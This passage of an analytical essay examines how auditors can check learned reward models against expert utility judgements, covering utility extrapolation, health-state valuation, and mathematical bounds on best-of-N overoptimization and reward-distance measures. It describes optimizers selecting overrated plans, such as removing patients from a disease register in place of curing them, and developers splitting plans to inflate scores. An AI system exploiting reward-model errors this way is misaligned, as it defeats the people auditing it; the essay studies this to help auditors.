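A flexible model can sometimes find the common structure by itself. *Tabular Foundation Models and the Unity of Economic Behaviour* (Aguiar, 2026) analyses an experiment in which the same people made choices about risk, time, losses, valuation and the interests of others. Aguiar hid one person's choices in one of these areas and used a model pretrained on tables of data to predict them from that person's other choices. The predictions were more accurate than the median of the training sample. This gain disappeared when Aguiar shuffled the visible choices among participants,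 so it must have come from something stable about each person. A single utility function, estimated on what the model had learned, kept most of the gain. But the model also had other participants' choices in the hidden area to learn from, whereas no expert has yet made any choice about a country that depends on automated care.

### What the guarantee assumes

Wu and coauthors also prove a guarantee about future samples. With 44 samples, one of them used for training, the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the errors has at least a 0.9 × 43/45 = 86% chance of containing the error on a 45th sample. They assume the new sample comes from the same process as the old ones, as it would if someone picked another experiment at random.

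They then relax this assumption. Suppose the new process can make any given kind of sample up to Γ times more or less likely than the old one did. The guarantee becomes

0.9 × 43 / (44 + Γ²),

and it applies to a wider range of errors. At Γ = 5 it is 56%, and at Γ = 10 it is 27%.

Optimization violates the original assumption because a system that searches for high scores does not pick its outcomes at random from the kinds that experts have assessed. It probably violates the relaxed assumption too. If the system reaches a kind of outcome that the old process never produced, no finite Γ is large enough and the guarantee no longer holds. The comparison between methods is more robust, because prospect theory had a lower worst-case error bound than the random forest for every Γ, at the median and at every higher percentile. An auditor can therefore be more confident about which method extrapolates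 better than about how large its errors will be.

### Larger stakes

The planning example requires a jump from gains of 100 to gains of 1,000. Holt and Laury (2002) studied a jump of this kind with money in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*. Their 212 participants, mostly students, made ten choices between a safer and a riskier lottery. The safer one paid $2.00 or $1.60, and the riskier one paid $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher prize rose from 10% in the first choice to 100% in the last. Someone who cares only about the average payoff picks the safer lottery four times and then switches, so additional safe choices indicate more aversion to risk.

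Holt and Laury then multiplied every prize by 20, 50 or 90. Most participants made the larger choices first hypothetically and then for cash. With prizes multiplied by 90, the risky lottery paid $346.50 or $9.

| Size of prizes | Average safe choices, hypothetical | Average safe choices, real money |
|---|---|---|
| Original | not tested | 5.2 |
| 20 times | 4.9 | 6.0 |
| 50 times | 5.1 | 6.8 |
| 90 times | 5.3 | 7.2 |

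With real money, people became much more cautious as the stakes rose. At the highest level, 90 times the base stakes, six of the 18 people refused the risky lottery until the large prize was certain. The groups at 50 and 90 times were small, but the increase in caution at 20 times was measured in 150 people.

These results bear directly on the two functions that fitted the planning example. A power function implies that multiplying every prize by the same number changes no choices, so it cannot explain the increase from 5.2 to 7.2. An exponential function makes the opposite mistake. If its parameter roughly matches the choices at the original stakes, it predicts nine safe choices at 20 times the stakes, where people made six. Holt and Laury got a good fit across the whole range from a function that combines the two,

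U(x) = (1 − exp(−a·x^(1−r))) / a,

with r = 0.269 and a = 0.029 for prizes in dollars. On these estimates, relative risk aversion, which a power function holds constant, rises from about 0.3 at $2 to about 1.2 at $180.

An auditor might therefore use the combined form for life-years, but it too can fit the experts' answers with many different parameter values. With an exponent of 0.85 on the gain, it exactly matches the utilities of 0.6 at 50 and 1 at 100 and gives 1,000 a utility of 3.0, so the risky plan would need a 33% chance of success. Other exponents can put the utility of 1,000 anywhere between the exponential function's 1.80 and the power function's 5.46. Holt and Laury could estimate both parameters because they asked about stakes ranging from a few dollars to a few hundred.

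The hypothetical answers are a bigger worry for an audit. They hardly changed with the stakes, as a power function predicts. An analyst who had only those answers would have concluded that the power function extends well, and would have been wrong about the same people's choices for cash. Of the 93 people who made both kinds of choice at 20 times the original stakes, 44 were more cautious with real money and 7 were less cautious. Experts who judge public-health plans nearly always answer hypothetically, because nobody can play out a lottery over 100,000 life-years to reward an honest answer.

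Harrison and colleagues (2005) objected that task order could have affected the experiment's results, since participants always faced the low stakes first. Holt and Laury (2005) replied with a new experiment without order effects, and the main findings held. Several later studies at modest stakes found little or no difference between paid and unpaid answers, so the two may differ only when the sums are large. It is also unclear whether people choosing for a population, with none of their own money at risk, would show the same difference.

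### Rabin's calibration theorem

Rabin (2000) proved in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* that under any concave utility function for wealth, even slight caution about modest bets implies absurd caution about large ones.

Take someone with wealth w who refuses an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110. The gain must add no more utility than the loss would take away. Write u′ for the utility of one extra dollar. Because the function is concave, each dollar of the gain is worth at least u′(w + 110), and each dollar of the loss is worth at most u′(w − 100). Therefore

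110 × u′(w + 110) ≤ 100 × u′(w − 100),

and the value of an extra dollar falls by at least one eleventh over a stretch of $210. If the person would refuse the bet at any level of wealth, the value falls by another eleventh over the next $210, and so on. After $21,000, an extra dollar is worth less than a ten-thousandth of what it was worth at the start. Even an unlimited fortune adds no more utility than 11 × $210 = $2,310 would at the starting value of a dollar. Losses, meanwhile, hurt more and more. Rabin's calculation, which is tighter than this one, shows that the person must refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 no matter how much they could win.

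A weaker condition than "at any level of wealth" has nearly the same effect. Suppose someone refuses an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $105 whenever their wealth is below $350,000, and nothing is known about their choices above that. If they have $340,000, they must also refuse an even chance of losing $4,000 or gaining $635,670.

The exponential function in the planning example is a case of Rabin's problem. The experts' answers imply this function if they would give the same answers whatever the population's initial health. Under it, an even chance of losing 86 outweighs an even chance of any gain, including the eradication of every disease. Few experts would accept this, even if they had given every answer that led to it.

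Cox and Sadiraj replied that Rabin's theorem concerns utility of total wealth. Schechter (2006), in a paper also titled *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, summarizes them as arguing that expected utility of income does not have the problem. A person may judge each gain or loss separately, and then refusing the same small bet at many levels of wealth reveals only one fact about their utility function. Defenders of Rabin answer that this gives up an important part of the usual theory, in which people care about their final wealth. Rabin suspected that people refuse small bets because they feel losses more strongly than gains.

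Schechter tested the reply by combining risky choices that people in Paraguay made in an experiment with survey data on their incomes. Their choices implied an average coefficient of relative risk aversion of 1.92, an ordinary value, if they could not save. If they could save, as people in fact can, the coefficients were in the thousands. People were apparently judging the bet in isolation from the rest of their finances. Abandoning expected utility does not automatically help, because *Calibration Results for Non-Expected Utility Theories* extends similar arguments to many of the alternatives.

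For an auditor, the dispute is about what the elicited function measures. The function in the planning example assigns utilities to gains from a single plan, so Rabin's theorem does not apply to it directly. But someone has to decide what counts as a single plan. Ten separate gains of 100 have a total utility of 10, while one gain of 1,000 has a utility of 5.46 under the power function and 1.80 under the exponential one. Unless the experts have said whether to value such gains separately or together, a developer could raise a system's measured value by dividing its plan into parts.

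### Health states that nobody valued directly

Governments use values for health states to decide which treatments to fund, so health economists have to estimate these values while these disputes continue. The EQ-5D-5L, a questionnaire from an international research network called the EuroQol Group, describes health on five dimensions: mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. Each has five levels, from no problems to extreme problems, which makes 5⁵ = 3,125 possible states. Under the standard protocol, interviewers ask people to value 86 of them directly, less than 3%, and researchers estimate the rest with a statistical model.

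Most of the interview consists of time trade-offs. A participant considers ten years in some state of ill health and says how many years in full health would be equally good. If the answer is six, the state has a value of 0.6. For states that a participant considers worse than death, the interviewer adds a period of full health before the illness, which allows values down to −1. Unlike a standard gamble, these questions involve no probabilities.

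The usual model is additive and has 20 parameters, one for each level below "no problems" on each dimension. To value a state that nobody assessed, an analyst starts from 1 and subtracts the five numbers that apply to it.

Rand-Hendriksen and colleagues tested how well this works in a 2017 paper, *Less Is More*, with data from Spain, Singapore and China. They left out each directly valued state in turn, fitted each model to the rest, and predicted the missing state's average value. They also left out whole blocks of states. As with the money lotteries, simpler models predicted the missing states better than the more flexible 20-parameter model did. The simplest had eight parameters, one for the importance of each dimension and three, shared by all the dimensions, for how bad the intermediate levels are.

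This is encouraging for estimating values that lie between those already elicited, which is all the EQ-5D-5L was designed to require. Every participant values the worst state, with extreme problems on all five dimensions, and full health has a value of 1 by definition. Any other state combines levels that participants have already considered. The equivalent in the planning example is a new combination of access and life-years, the favourable case from the previous section.

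Omitting the worst state and inferring its value from milder ones would be unwise. National studies have put its value at −0.025 in Japan, −0.285 in England and −0.865 in Indonesia. Differences in interviewing and modelling may account for some of this spread, but probably no one could have predicted these values from answers about mild pain.

The questionnaire also has no dimension for sight. A blind person may report trouble with usual activities, but no combination of levels describes blindness. Researchers have tried adding dimensions for vision, hearing and tiredness, and each one requires new interviews.

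### Judgements about unfamiliar outcomes

The worry that answers about unfamiliar outcomes depend on the wording draws on decades of psychology experiments, as does Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' view that people construct their preferences. In 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets, one with a high chance of a modest prize and the other with a low chance of a large one. Many people chose the first bet but set a higher price on the second, and 127 of the 173 participants did this every time they chose the first. The prices people set can also depend on whether they are buying or selling. Holt and Laury cite an experiment by Kachelmeier and Shehata in which the prices people demanded to sell a lottery implied that they liked risk, while the prices they offered to buy one implied that they disliked it.

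Even familiar objects can produce such reversals. Christopher Hsee asked people to price two second-hand music dictionaries, one with 10,000 entries and in perfect condition, the other with 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered $24 for the intact one and $20 for the torn one. People who saw both offered $19 for the intact one and $27 for the torn one. A number of entries is hard to judge on its own without knowing how many a music dictionary normally has. A number of life-years could easily be just as hard to judge on its own.

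Large numbers cause a related error, which psychologists call scope insensitivity. William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay to keep migratory birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answer was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. An analyst who took these amounts at face value would fit a power function with an exponent of about 0.02, compared with 0.737 in the planning example. David Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues found something similar when they asked how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when the disease threatened 15,000 people and 100,000 when it threatened 290,000, so people seemed to judge the proportion saved more than the number.

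Economists who defend such surveys, notably Richard Carson, point out that many other surveys do find higher payments for larger benefits, and blame the flat results on poor design. They have a point, since what people can afford also limits their payments. But if experts say that a gain of 1,000 is only slightly better than a gain of 100, an auditor still cannot tell from the numbers alone whether they hold a considered view that favours a bounded utility function or have no feeling for the difference.

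Very small probabilities distort answers too. Cumulative prospect theory, in the version that Wu and the coauthors tested, replaces a probability p with the weight

w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ).

With δ = 0.8 and γ = 0.6, chosen for illustration, a 1% chance has a weight of about 4.8%, and a one-in-a-million chance has a weight of about 1 in 5,000. Suppose an expert with these weights is indifferent between a certain gain of 50 and a lottery with a 1% chance of losing 500 and a 99% chance of gaining 100. An auditor who assumes expected utility solves 0.6 = 0.99 × 1 + 0.01v and concludes that the loss has a utility of −39. With the expert's actual weights, the utility is about −7.3. The concavity check from the previous section would not reveal the mistake, because both figures satisfy its bound of −6.

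The error can also go the other way. Kahneman and Tversky, who developed prospect theory, noted that people sometimes ignore very unlikely events. An expert who did this would accept a tiny chance of disaster in return for almost no benefit, and the fitted function would score the disaster as harmless. Expert training may reduce both errors, but it is unlikely to remove them for events that no expert has seen.

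### Transformative experience

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that even a careful and unbiased judge cannot evaluate some outcomes in advance. Her 2014 book *Transformative Experience* considers experiences that teach people something they could not have learned in any other way and also change what they care about. Her main example is having a first child, and she also discusses becoming a vampire. People usually decide how much they would value an outcome by imagining what it would be like. They cannot do this for a transformative experience, so they cannot assign it a utility. Their preferences may also change if they go ahead, and it is unclear whether the old or the new preferences should guide the decision.

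Richard Pettigrew replies that not knowing a utility is just another kind of uncertainty, which decision theory can handle. Someone who thinks an outcome has a 70% chance of being worth 2 and a 30% chance of being worth −4 can use the average, 0.2. Elizabeth Harman adds that people can rely on what others tell them. Someone who has never had a child can learn a good deal from parents about whether they are glad they had children.

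Paul answers that a person who bases such a decision on statistics about other people gives up something important, the chance to choose a life from their own point of view. This worry seems reasonable for parenthood, but it has much less force for public health. Officials who plan for millions of people should rely on evidence about those people rather than on what they can personally imagine.

Pettigrew's and Harman's replies work better when somebody has already had the experience. Parents can describe having children, and people with a particular illness can describe living with it, but nobody has lived in a country where every clinic depends on automated care. An expert could still state probabilities for how good it would be, as Pettigrew recommends, but they would be guesses, and the average would not show how little supports them. A trial in one district would provide some testimony,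 but its residents could still travel to an ordinary clinic in the next district, so they could not report what it is like when none remain.

Even when testimony is plentiful, someone has to decide whose preferences count. People with a chronic illness often value their own health more highly than the public values the same condition. They may have learned that the illness is less bad than outsiders suppose, or lowered their expectations. The EQ-5D-5L value sets normally use the public's answers, a choice about whose judgement to trust that could not have been settled by more data about either group.

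### What decomposition and better descriptions can repair

Some of these problems have practical remedies. Breaking an outcome into smaller parts (decomposition) helps with scope. To assess the value of saving 200,000 lives, an analyst can ask an expert whether the last thousand lives matter as much as the first thousand, which the expert can answer without a feel for the total. Showing outcomes side by side also helps, for the same reason it helped with the dictionaries.

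Analysts can also avoid tiny probabilities. With the weights in the earlier example, a one-in-three chance has a weight of about 0.35, close to its actual probability. So an auditor could ask experts to compare a one-in-three chance of losing 500 with a smaller certain loss, then use a second question to link that smaller loss to the assessed range. But errors multiply along the chain. If each of three links overstates a ratio by 10%, the final value is 33% too high.

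Better descriptions help when experts lack facts that someone else knows. A plan for automated care becomes easier to judge when experts know how long patients would wait, how often the system would make mistakes, and who could overrule it. An auditor can test whether a description is adequate by asking experts to value the same outcome in two ways, for instance by making a choice and by naming a price. If the answers still differ widely, they depend mostly on how the question was asked. Agreement is weaker evidence that the description is adequate, because the same misunderstanding may affect both answers.

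Decomposition has its own problems. Psychologists have found that people give an objective more total weight when the analyst splits it into several parts, so the choice of attributes affects the result. Adding up the values of the parts may also misjudge the whole. Long waits might be tolerable if patients can go elsewhere, and mistakes might be tolerable if doctors can correct them, but a plan that removed both safeguards could be far worse than the sum suggests.

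Neither remedy reaches an attribute that nobody has thought to include, such as whether a country that has stopped training doctors could start again.

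## How large an error can good agreement hide once a policy is optimized?

Better questions can make the experts' answers more reliable, but an audit still tests the reward model on different outcomes from those the optimized policy produces. To isolate the effect of this difference, suppose the standard is exactly right about every outcome, and the auditor finds that the reward model's scores are close to the true utilities on the test outcomes. How far off could the scores be, on average, on the outcomes the policy produces?

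### The central inequality

Write μ(o) for the probability of outcome o in the test and π(o) for its probability under the policy. The error e(o) is the reward model's score for o minus its true utility. The auditor can estimate the mean squared error under the test distribution,

ε² = Σ μ(o) e(o)²,

but wants to know the average size of the error under the policy, Σ π(o)|e(o)|. The coverage coefficient links the two:

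C = Σ π(o) × π(o)/μ(o).

C is the ratio of an outcome's probability under the policy to its probability under the test distribution, averaged over the outcomes the policy produces. If the two distributions are the same, C is 1. If the policy produces only outcomes that made up 1% of the test distribution, in the same proportions relative to each other, each is 100 times as likely as before and C is 100.

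The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that for any two lists of numbers, the sum of their products is at most the square root of the first list's sum of squares times the square root of the second's. Let the first list be π(o)/√μ(o) and the second √μ(o) × |e(o)|. Each product is π(o)|e(o)|, so

Σ π(o)|e(o)| ≤ √(Σ π(o)²/μ(o)) × √(Σ μ(o)e(o)²) = √(C × ε²).

The average error under the policy is therefore at most √C times the root-mean-square error in the test. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) uses this step to analyse the effect of choosing the highest-scoring of a language model's outputs.

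The two sides are equal when the error on each outcome is proportional to π(o)/μ(o), so that the error is largest on the outcomes that optimization makes most common relative to μ. This is somewhat plausible because optimization favours high scores, and an outcome can score highly because the reward model overrates it.

The inequality requires a numerical error, with scores and utilities on the same scale, so pairwise accuracy cannot replace it. The auditor should also measure the error on single outcomes, because an ε calculated from lotteries can be too small. For example, if the reward model overrates one outcome by 0.3 and underrates another by 0.3, its error on an even chance of the two is zero.

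### What selecting the best of N does to the bound

For best-of-N, the coefficient has a simple formula. Assume that the test outcomes and the N candidates come from the same source and that no two scores are tied. Let t be the fraction of outcomes that score lower than a given one, so t = 0.99 at the 99th percentile. The winner is below t only if all N candidates are, which has probability tᴺ. An outcome at t is therefore N × tᴺ⁻¹ times as likely to win as to appear in the test, and

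C = ∫₀¹ (N × tᴺ⁻¹)² dt = N²/(2N − 1),

which is about N/2 when N is large.

A root-mean-square error of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 would look excellent in an audit. At N = 100, C is about 50 and the bound on the average error is 0.35. At N = 1,000, the bound is 1.12, which is more than the whole scale, so it rules out no possible error. To lower that bound to 0.05, the auditor would need a root-mean-square error of about 0.002.

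An error this large is possible at N = 100. Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the reward model overrates the outcome at percentile t by 0.705 × t⁹⁹. The root mean square error is then 0.05. The error is below 0.005 for the lower 95% of outcomes, but it is 0.26 at the 99th percentile and 0.71 at the top.

| Candidates | Coverage coefficient | Bound on average error | Average error in the example | Average true utility in the example |
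|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 1.12 | 0.64 | 0.36 |

True utility peaks at about 0.85 with 12 candidates. With 1,000 candidates, selection does worse than picking one at random, even though the average score rises to 0.999.

An auditor's lotteries usually come from a different source than the system's candidates. If the system proposes some outcomes up to five times as often as the test included them, C can be five times as large, and the bound at N = 100 rises from 0.35 to 0.79.

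If the policy can produce an outcome that had no chance of appearing in the test, the ratio π(o)/μ(o) is infinite and there is no bound. The gain of 1,000 in the planning example is such an outcome, so even a one-in-a-million chance of it makes C infinite. If scores and utilities were both limited to between 0 and 1, that chance could add at most a millionth to the average error, but the experts' answers don't limit the utility of 1,000 in this way.

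An average is a crude summary if a single untested outcome can make it infinite. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a finer measure, the coverage profile. In an audit, the profile would give, for each number M, the share of the policy's outcomes that are at least M times as likely under the policy as in the test. If a policy has a one-in-a-million chance of producing an untested outcome and otherwise matches the test, its profile is one in a million for every M from 2 upwards. The profile measures how often the policy produces untested outcomes, but not how much harm they do.

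The profile is also hard to estimate because, as Chen and colleagues point out, it depends on probabilities that are generally unknown. Best-of-N is an easy case because the formula requires only N. For a policy that allocates a health budget, someone would have to know how likely each result is, including results that have never occurred.

### Regret that no algorithm can avoid

An error in the scores does harm only if it leads to a worse choice. Regret measures that harm as the true utility lost by following the chosen policy instead of the best available one. Suppose developers choose the policy with the highest average score. Its score is at least as high as the best policy's, so any regret must come from overrating the chosen policy, underrating the best one, or both. Applying the inequality to each gives

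regret ≤ √(C_best × ε²) + √(C_chosen × ε²).

The test therefore has to cover good plans that the system rejected as well as the plan it chose.

A cleverer algorithm cannot remove this dependence on coverage. Huang and colleagues prove that for any algorithm, and any level of coverage C* from 16 up to the largest the problem allows, there is a case in which the reward model has mean squared error of at most ε², some better policy has a coverage coefficient of at most C*, and the algorithm's regret is at least

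¼ × √(C* × ε²).

With a root-mean-square error of 0.05, this is 0.09 at C* = 50 and 0.25 at C* = 400.

In the proof, the reward model gives every outcome a score of zero. The algorithm must still choose a policy, and an adversary then chooses the true utilities, within the limit on mean squared error. The adversary makes the starting policy better if the algorithm has moved far from it, and a distant policy better if the algorithm has stayed close, so neither choice is safe against every utility function that the test allows.

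The proof does not imply that experts' real utilities resemble the adversary's. An auditor would also reject a reward model that scored everything at zero. A more informative model makes the adversary's task harder, because the true utilities have to stay close to scores that favour the chosen policy. But an auditor who knows only ε and C* cannot rule out the bad case. To guarantee a smaller bound, the auditor needs to know more about where the errors are.

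### More candidates help, then harm

The same paper gives a guarantee for best-of-N. Leaving out a constant factor, and provided N is large enough, the regret is at most

R × C* × log(R/ε)/N + √(N × ε²),

where R is the highest possible utility and C* is the coverage coefficient of the policy with which best-of-N is compared. The first term falls as N rises, because a larger sample is more likely to contain something as good as that policy would produce. The second rises because a larger sample is also more likely to contain something the reward model badly overrates.

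The best N balances the two terms and makes the upper bound on regret roughly proportional to ε^(2/3), so cutting the reward model's error to an eighth cuts this bound only to a quarter. The lower bound for all algorithms allows an eightfold cut, and a more cautious selection rule in the same paper achieves it.

Huang and colleagues also prove that best-of-N cannot do better in general. A policy can have good coverage on average even when its best outcomes are extremely rare under the starting policy. In their construction, each outcome is a quarter as likely as the one before under the starting policy, but half as likely under the better policy, up to some cut-off. With a cut-off of ten steps, the better policy's coverage coefficient is only about 4.3, although its rarest outcomes are 1,024 times as likely as under the starting policy. Best-of-N needs a large sample to find such outcomes,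 and a large sample is also more likely to include rare errors. If no outcome is more than a moderate number of times likelier under the better policy, best-of-N comes close to the optimal guarantee when developers choose N well.

A simpler case in the appendix uses only three outcomes to show the harm from rare errors. Most candidates are worthless, some are perfect, and a few are flawed but get the top score. With N candidates, each has probability 1/(2N) of being flawed, and a flawed candidate's true utility is √N × ε lower than a perfect one's. With 100 candidates and ε = 0.05, one outcome in 200 is flawed and is worth 0.5 instead of 1. The sample has a 39% chance of containing at least one flawed candidate, and best-of-N then always selects one, so the regret is at least 0.2. With 400 candidates and the same ε, one outcome in 800 is flawed and can be worth nothing.

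The flawed outcome differs for each N, so this is a sequence of separate bad cases, not one system getting steadily worse. In a single problem with a fixed reward model, the harm cannot exceed the utility range. But developers rarely know in advance which N is too large, and Huang and colleagues note that the turning point can differ between prompts. In their experiments, with up to 8,192 candidates, the decline appeared with some reward models but not others.

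### Why a good average can miss the worst errors

Suppose the reward model scores every plan correctly except for 0.1% of plans, which are worth nothing but get the top score. These plans might shorten a disease register by removing patients instead of curing them. The mean squared error is then about 0.001, and the root-mean-square error is about 0.03, lower than the 0.05 in the earlier example. The model also ranks at least 99.8% of randomly chosen pairs correctly, because only about 0.2% of pairs include one of the bad plans.

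If one plan in 1,000 is worthless, an auditor who tests 300 plans at random has a 74% chance (0.999³⁰⁰) of missing every worthless one and measuring zero error. If the system then generates 1,000 candidates, there is a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that at least one is worthless, in which case best-of-N selects a worthless plan. The chance that the audit finds no error and the system then selects a worthless plan is about 47%.

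The auditor needs overrated plans to be rare among all plans, while the developer needs them to be rare among the highest-scoring ones. Finding no overrated plans in 300 random tests is poor evidence even that they are rare among all plans. At the usual 95% confidence level, that result is consistent with a reward model that overrates 1% of plans. If the model does overrate 1%, a random sample of 1,000 plans would almost certainly include an overrated one.

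In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) prove that a sufficiently low test error guarantees low worst-case regret, but that any fixed test error can still occur with high regret. They call the combination of low test error and high regret an error-regret mismatch. The coverage inequality helps explain why both results hold. If every outcome has a test probability of at least m, every policy's coverage coefficient is at most 1/m, so a small enough ε keeps the error low under every policy. But with 10,000 equally likely outcomes, 1/m is 10,000, and keeping the average error below 0.05 for every policy would require a root-mean-square error of 0.0005. No single value of ε is small enough for every test distribution, because m can always be smaller.

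### Distances between reward functions

Some researchers have looked for a measure of disagreement that predicts regret better than squared error does. Squared error can be small even when a reward model ranks every outcome in reverse. If all the true utilities lie between 0.48 and 0.52, such a model can have an error of no more than 0.04. More generally, Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that two reward functions can be arbitrarily close in squared distance and still rank policies in opposite orders. They can also be arbitrarily far apart and rank every policy identically, if one is a large multiple of the other.

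Training a policy on the learned reward function and watching what it does has a different weakness, which is that it can miss errors about outcomes the policy doesn't currently choose. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and a learned function that ranks A first but C above B. The policy chooses A and looks perfectly aligned, but if A later becomes unavailable, it chooses C, the user's least preferred outcome.

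Gleave and colleagues therefore proposed a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which compares the functions without training a policy. It applies to decisions that unfold over time, where a reward function assigns a number to each transition (a state, an action and the state that follows). Calculating EPIC takes two steps:

1. Remove potential shaping, a kind of difference that never changes which policy is best. Leaving aside the discounting of later rewards, paying a planner a bonus for opening a clinic and charging the same amount for closing one is potential shaping, because payments and charges cancel whenever the planner returns to the same state.
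2. Calculate the correlation ρ between the two adjusted functions over a chosen distribution of transitions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2).

The distance is 0 for equivalent functions and 1 for exactly opposed ones. A correlation of 0.99 gives a distance of 0.07.

Gleave and colleagues prove that if a system follows the optimal policy for the learned function instead of the optimal policy for the true function R, its regret is at most

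16 × K × ‖R‖₂ × D / (1 − γ).

Here D is the EPIC distance, ‖R‖₂ measures the overall size of the numbers in R, and γ is the discount factor, which is closer to 1 when later rewards count for more. The coverage factor K is large enough that no transition is more than K times as likely under either optimal policy as in the chosen distribution. K plays the same role as C but depends on the largest ratio instead of the average one.

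K can be very large. If every transition has the same probability, K is guaranteed only to be at most the number of states squared times the number of actions, which is 40,000 on a 10-by-10 grid with four actions. With γ = 0.95, the multiplier in front of ‖R‖₂ × D is then 12.8 million, so the distance D would have to be below about one in 13 million to guarantee regret smaller than ‖R‖₂.

Leaving out transitions that cannot happen reduces K. But *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) points out that EPIC's first step averages rewards over many transitions and can go badly wrong when most of them are missing from the sample. An agent that can move only to neighbouring squares of the 10-by-10 grid experiences fewer than 400 transitions, whereas there would be at least 10,000 if it could move from any square to any square.

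Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, raise the more basic objection that a small EPIC distance does not guarantee small regret relative to the gap in value between the best and worst policies. EPIC's regret bound scales with ‖R‖₂, which can be very large even when the choice of policy makes little difference. Suppose a reward function has huge values on transitions that hardly ever occur, while the best and worst policies differ in value by 1. A regret of 1 is then the largest possible, but it is tiny compared with ‖R‖₂, so the bound permits it even at a small EPIC distance.

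Skalse and colleagues call a distance d sound if there is a constant U such that, whenever the learned function ranks one policy at least as high as another, choosing that policy costs at most

U × (value of the best policy − value of the worst policy) × d,

with all values measured by the true function. They prove that EPIC fails this test in every environment they consider. They also show that it can give a positive distance to two functions that rank all policies identically, so a large distance does not prove that anything is wrong.

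Their alternative is a family of distances called STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison). These also ignore a second harmless difference, in which reward moves between the possible results of an action without changing the action's average reward. STARC distances give both an upper and a lower bound on worst-case regret, and any other distance that does so must agree with them up to constant factors. Across 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, the correlation with regret was 0.856 for a STARC distance and 0.778 for EPIC.

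The objection seems right, since an auditor cares about how much of the available value a policy loses. STARC is harder to measure accurately outside small environments. In a test with a simulated robot arm, the estimated distance between two equivalent reward functions was about 0.9, when the true distance was 0. The estimates did put the five functions tested in the expected order.

Both distances also require a value for every transition they include, so outside the assessed range they would compare the reward model with values the auditor chose to extend the standard. Gleave and colleagues point out that EPIC distances obey the triangle inequality, so the reward model's distance from the experts' true function is at most its distance from the standard plus the standard's distance from the true function. An auditor can calculate the first term, but the second is unknown wherever the experts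 have not answered.

### When the gap is mild

The worst cases are much less severe when the policy stays close to the test distribution. Choosing the better of two candidates has a coverage coefficient of 4/3, which raises the bound only from 0.05 to 0.058. With four candidates, the bound is 0.076. An auditor can accept errors of this size in many applications, provided the test outcomes come from the same source as the candidates.

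Developers can also move the test distribution along with the policy. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) studies a method that collects a new batch of comparisons from the current policy after each update. If the batches are large enough, each update brings the policy closer to the target, which makes the next batch more informative. The number of comparisons needed for a final error of δ is then proportional to log(1/δ), whereas a method that draws all its comparisons from the starting policy may need a number proportional to 1/δ². Reducing the error from 0.1 to 0.01 doubles the first number and multiplies the second by 100. The proof assumes that judges can compare whatever the current policy produces and that their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. Both assumptions are reasonable when the outcome being judged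 is a slightly better summary of a news article, but doubtful when it is a country that depends on automated care.

The gap is also mild when errors are unrelated to the score. If high-scoring and low-scoring outcomes have the same average error, the average error under best-of-N stays the same however large N is.

Ordinary measurement noise is a slightly worse case, because selection favors candidates whose errors raise their scores. Suppose true utilities are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the reward model adds independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. On average, a fifth of any candidate's lead over the mean score is then due to error. The highest-scoring of N candidates has an average error of 0.056 at N = 100 and 0.072 at N = 1,000, far below the bounds of 0.35 and 1.12, and its average true utility keeps rising with N.

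An auditor should not rely on the overall correlation between error and score to check for this case. In the example where the reward model overrates 0.1% of plans, that correlation is only about 0.05 if scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, because the other 99.9% of plans have no error.

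## Can more elicitation keep up with a stronger optimizer?

An auditor who worries about untested outcomes can ask the experts more questions. But developers can also search through more candidates or train for longer, which moves the policy further from the outcomes the experts judged. In two mathematical results from 2026, the number of answers needed grows very quickly as the optimizer gets stronger. Both results assume that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of another.

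### The most that M comparisons can add

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, study a system that chooses one outcome from a large collection. The true value of each outcome is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Experts have compared M pairs of outcomes, and whoever picked the pairs did not know any of the values. In a given situation, each outcome is available with probability p. A policy that ignores the experts' answers gets an average outcome. The gain, Δ, is how much better than average a policy can do by using them, and

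Δ ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

K is the divergence budget, which limits how far the policy can move from its starting point. Divergence is related to the coverage coefficient, but it averages the natural logarithm of how many times likelier each outcome has become, instead of the number itself. For best-of-N, the divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, or about 3.6 when N is 100.

The term with K limits the gain from optimization, however good the data are. The term with M limits the gain from the data, however strong the optimizer is. The key step in proving the data limit is that outcomes the experts never compared carry no information in this model. Such an outcome has an average expected value whatever the experts said about the others, so choosing it gains nothing. M comparisons involve at most 2M outcomes, of which about 2pM are available at once. The policy can do no better than pick the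 best of these, and the best of n independent normal values is on average at most σ√(2 log n) above the mean. (The extra 1 in the formula allows for choosing an uncompared outcome instead.)

More careful answers would not raise this ceiling, because the proof already assumes that the policy picks the best compared outcome every time, as if each comparison had revealed both values exactly.

If every outcome is always available (p = 1), the ceiling rises like this:

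| Comparisons | Highest possible gain from the data | Candidates at which the data become the tighter limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.90σ | 5,400 |
| 10,000 | 4.45σ | 54,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.39σ | 5.4 million |
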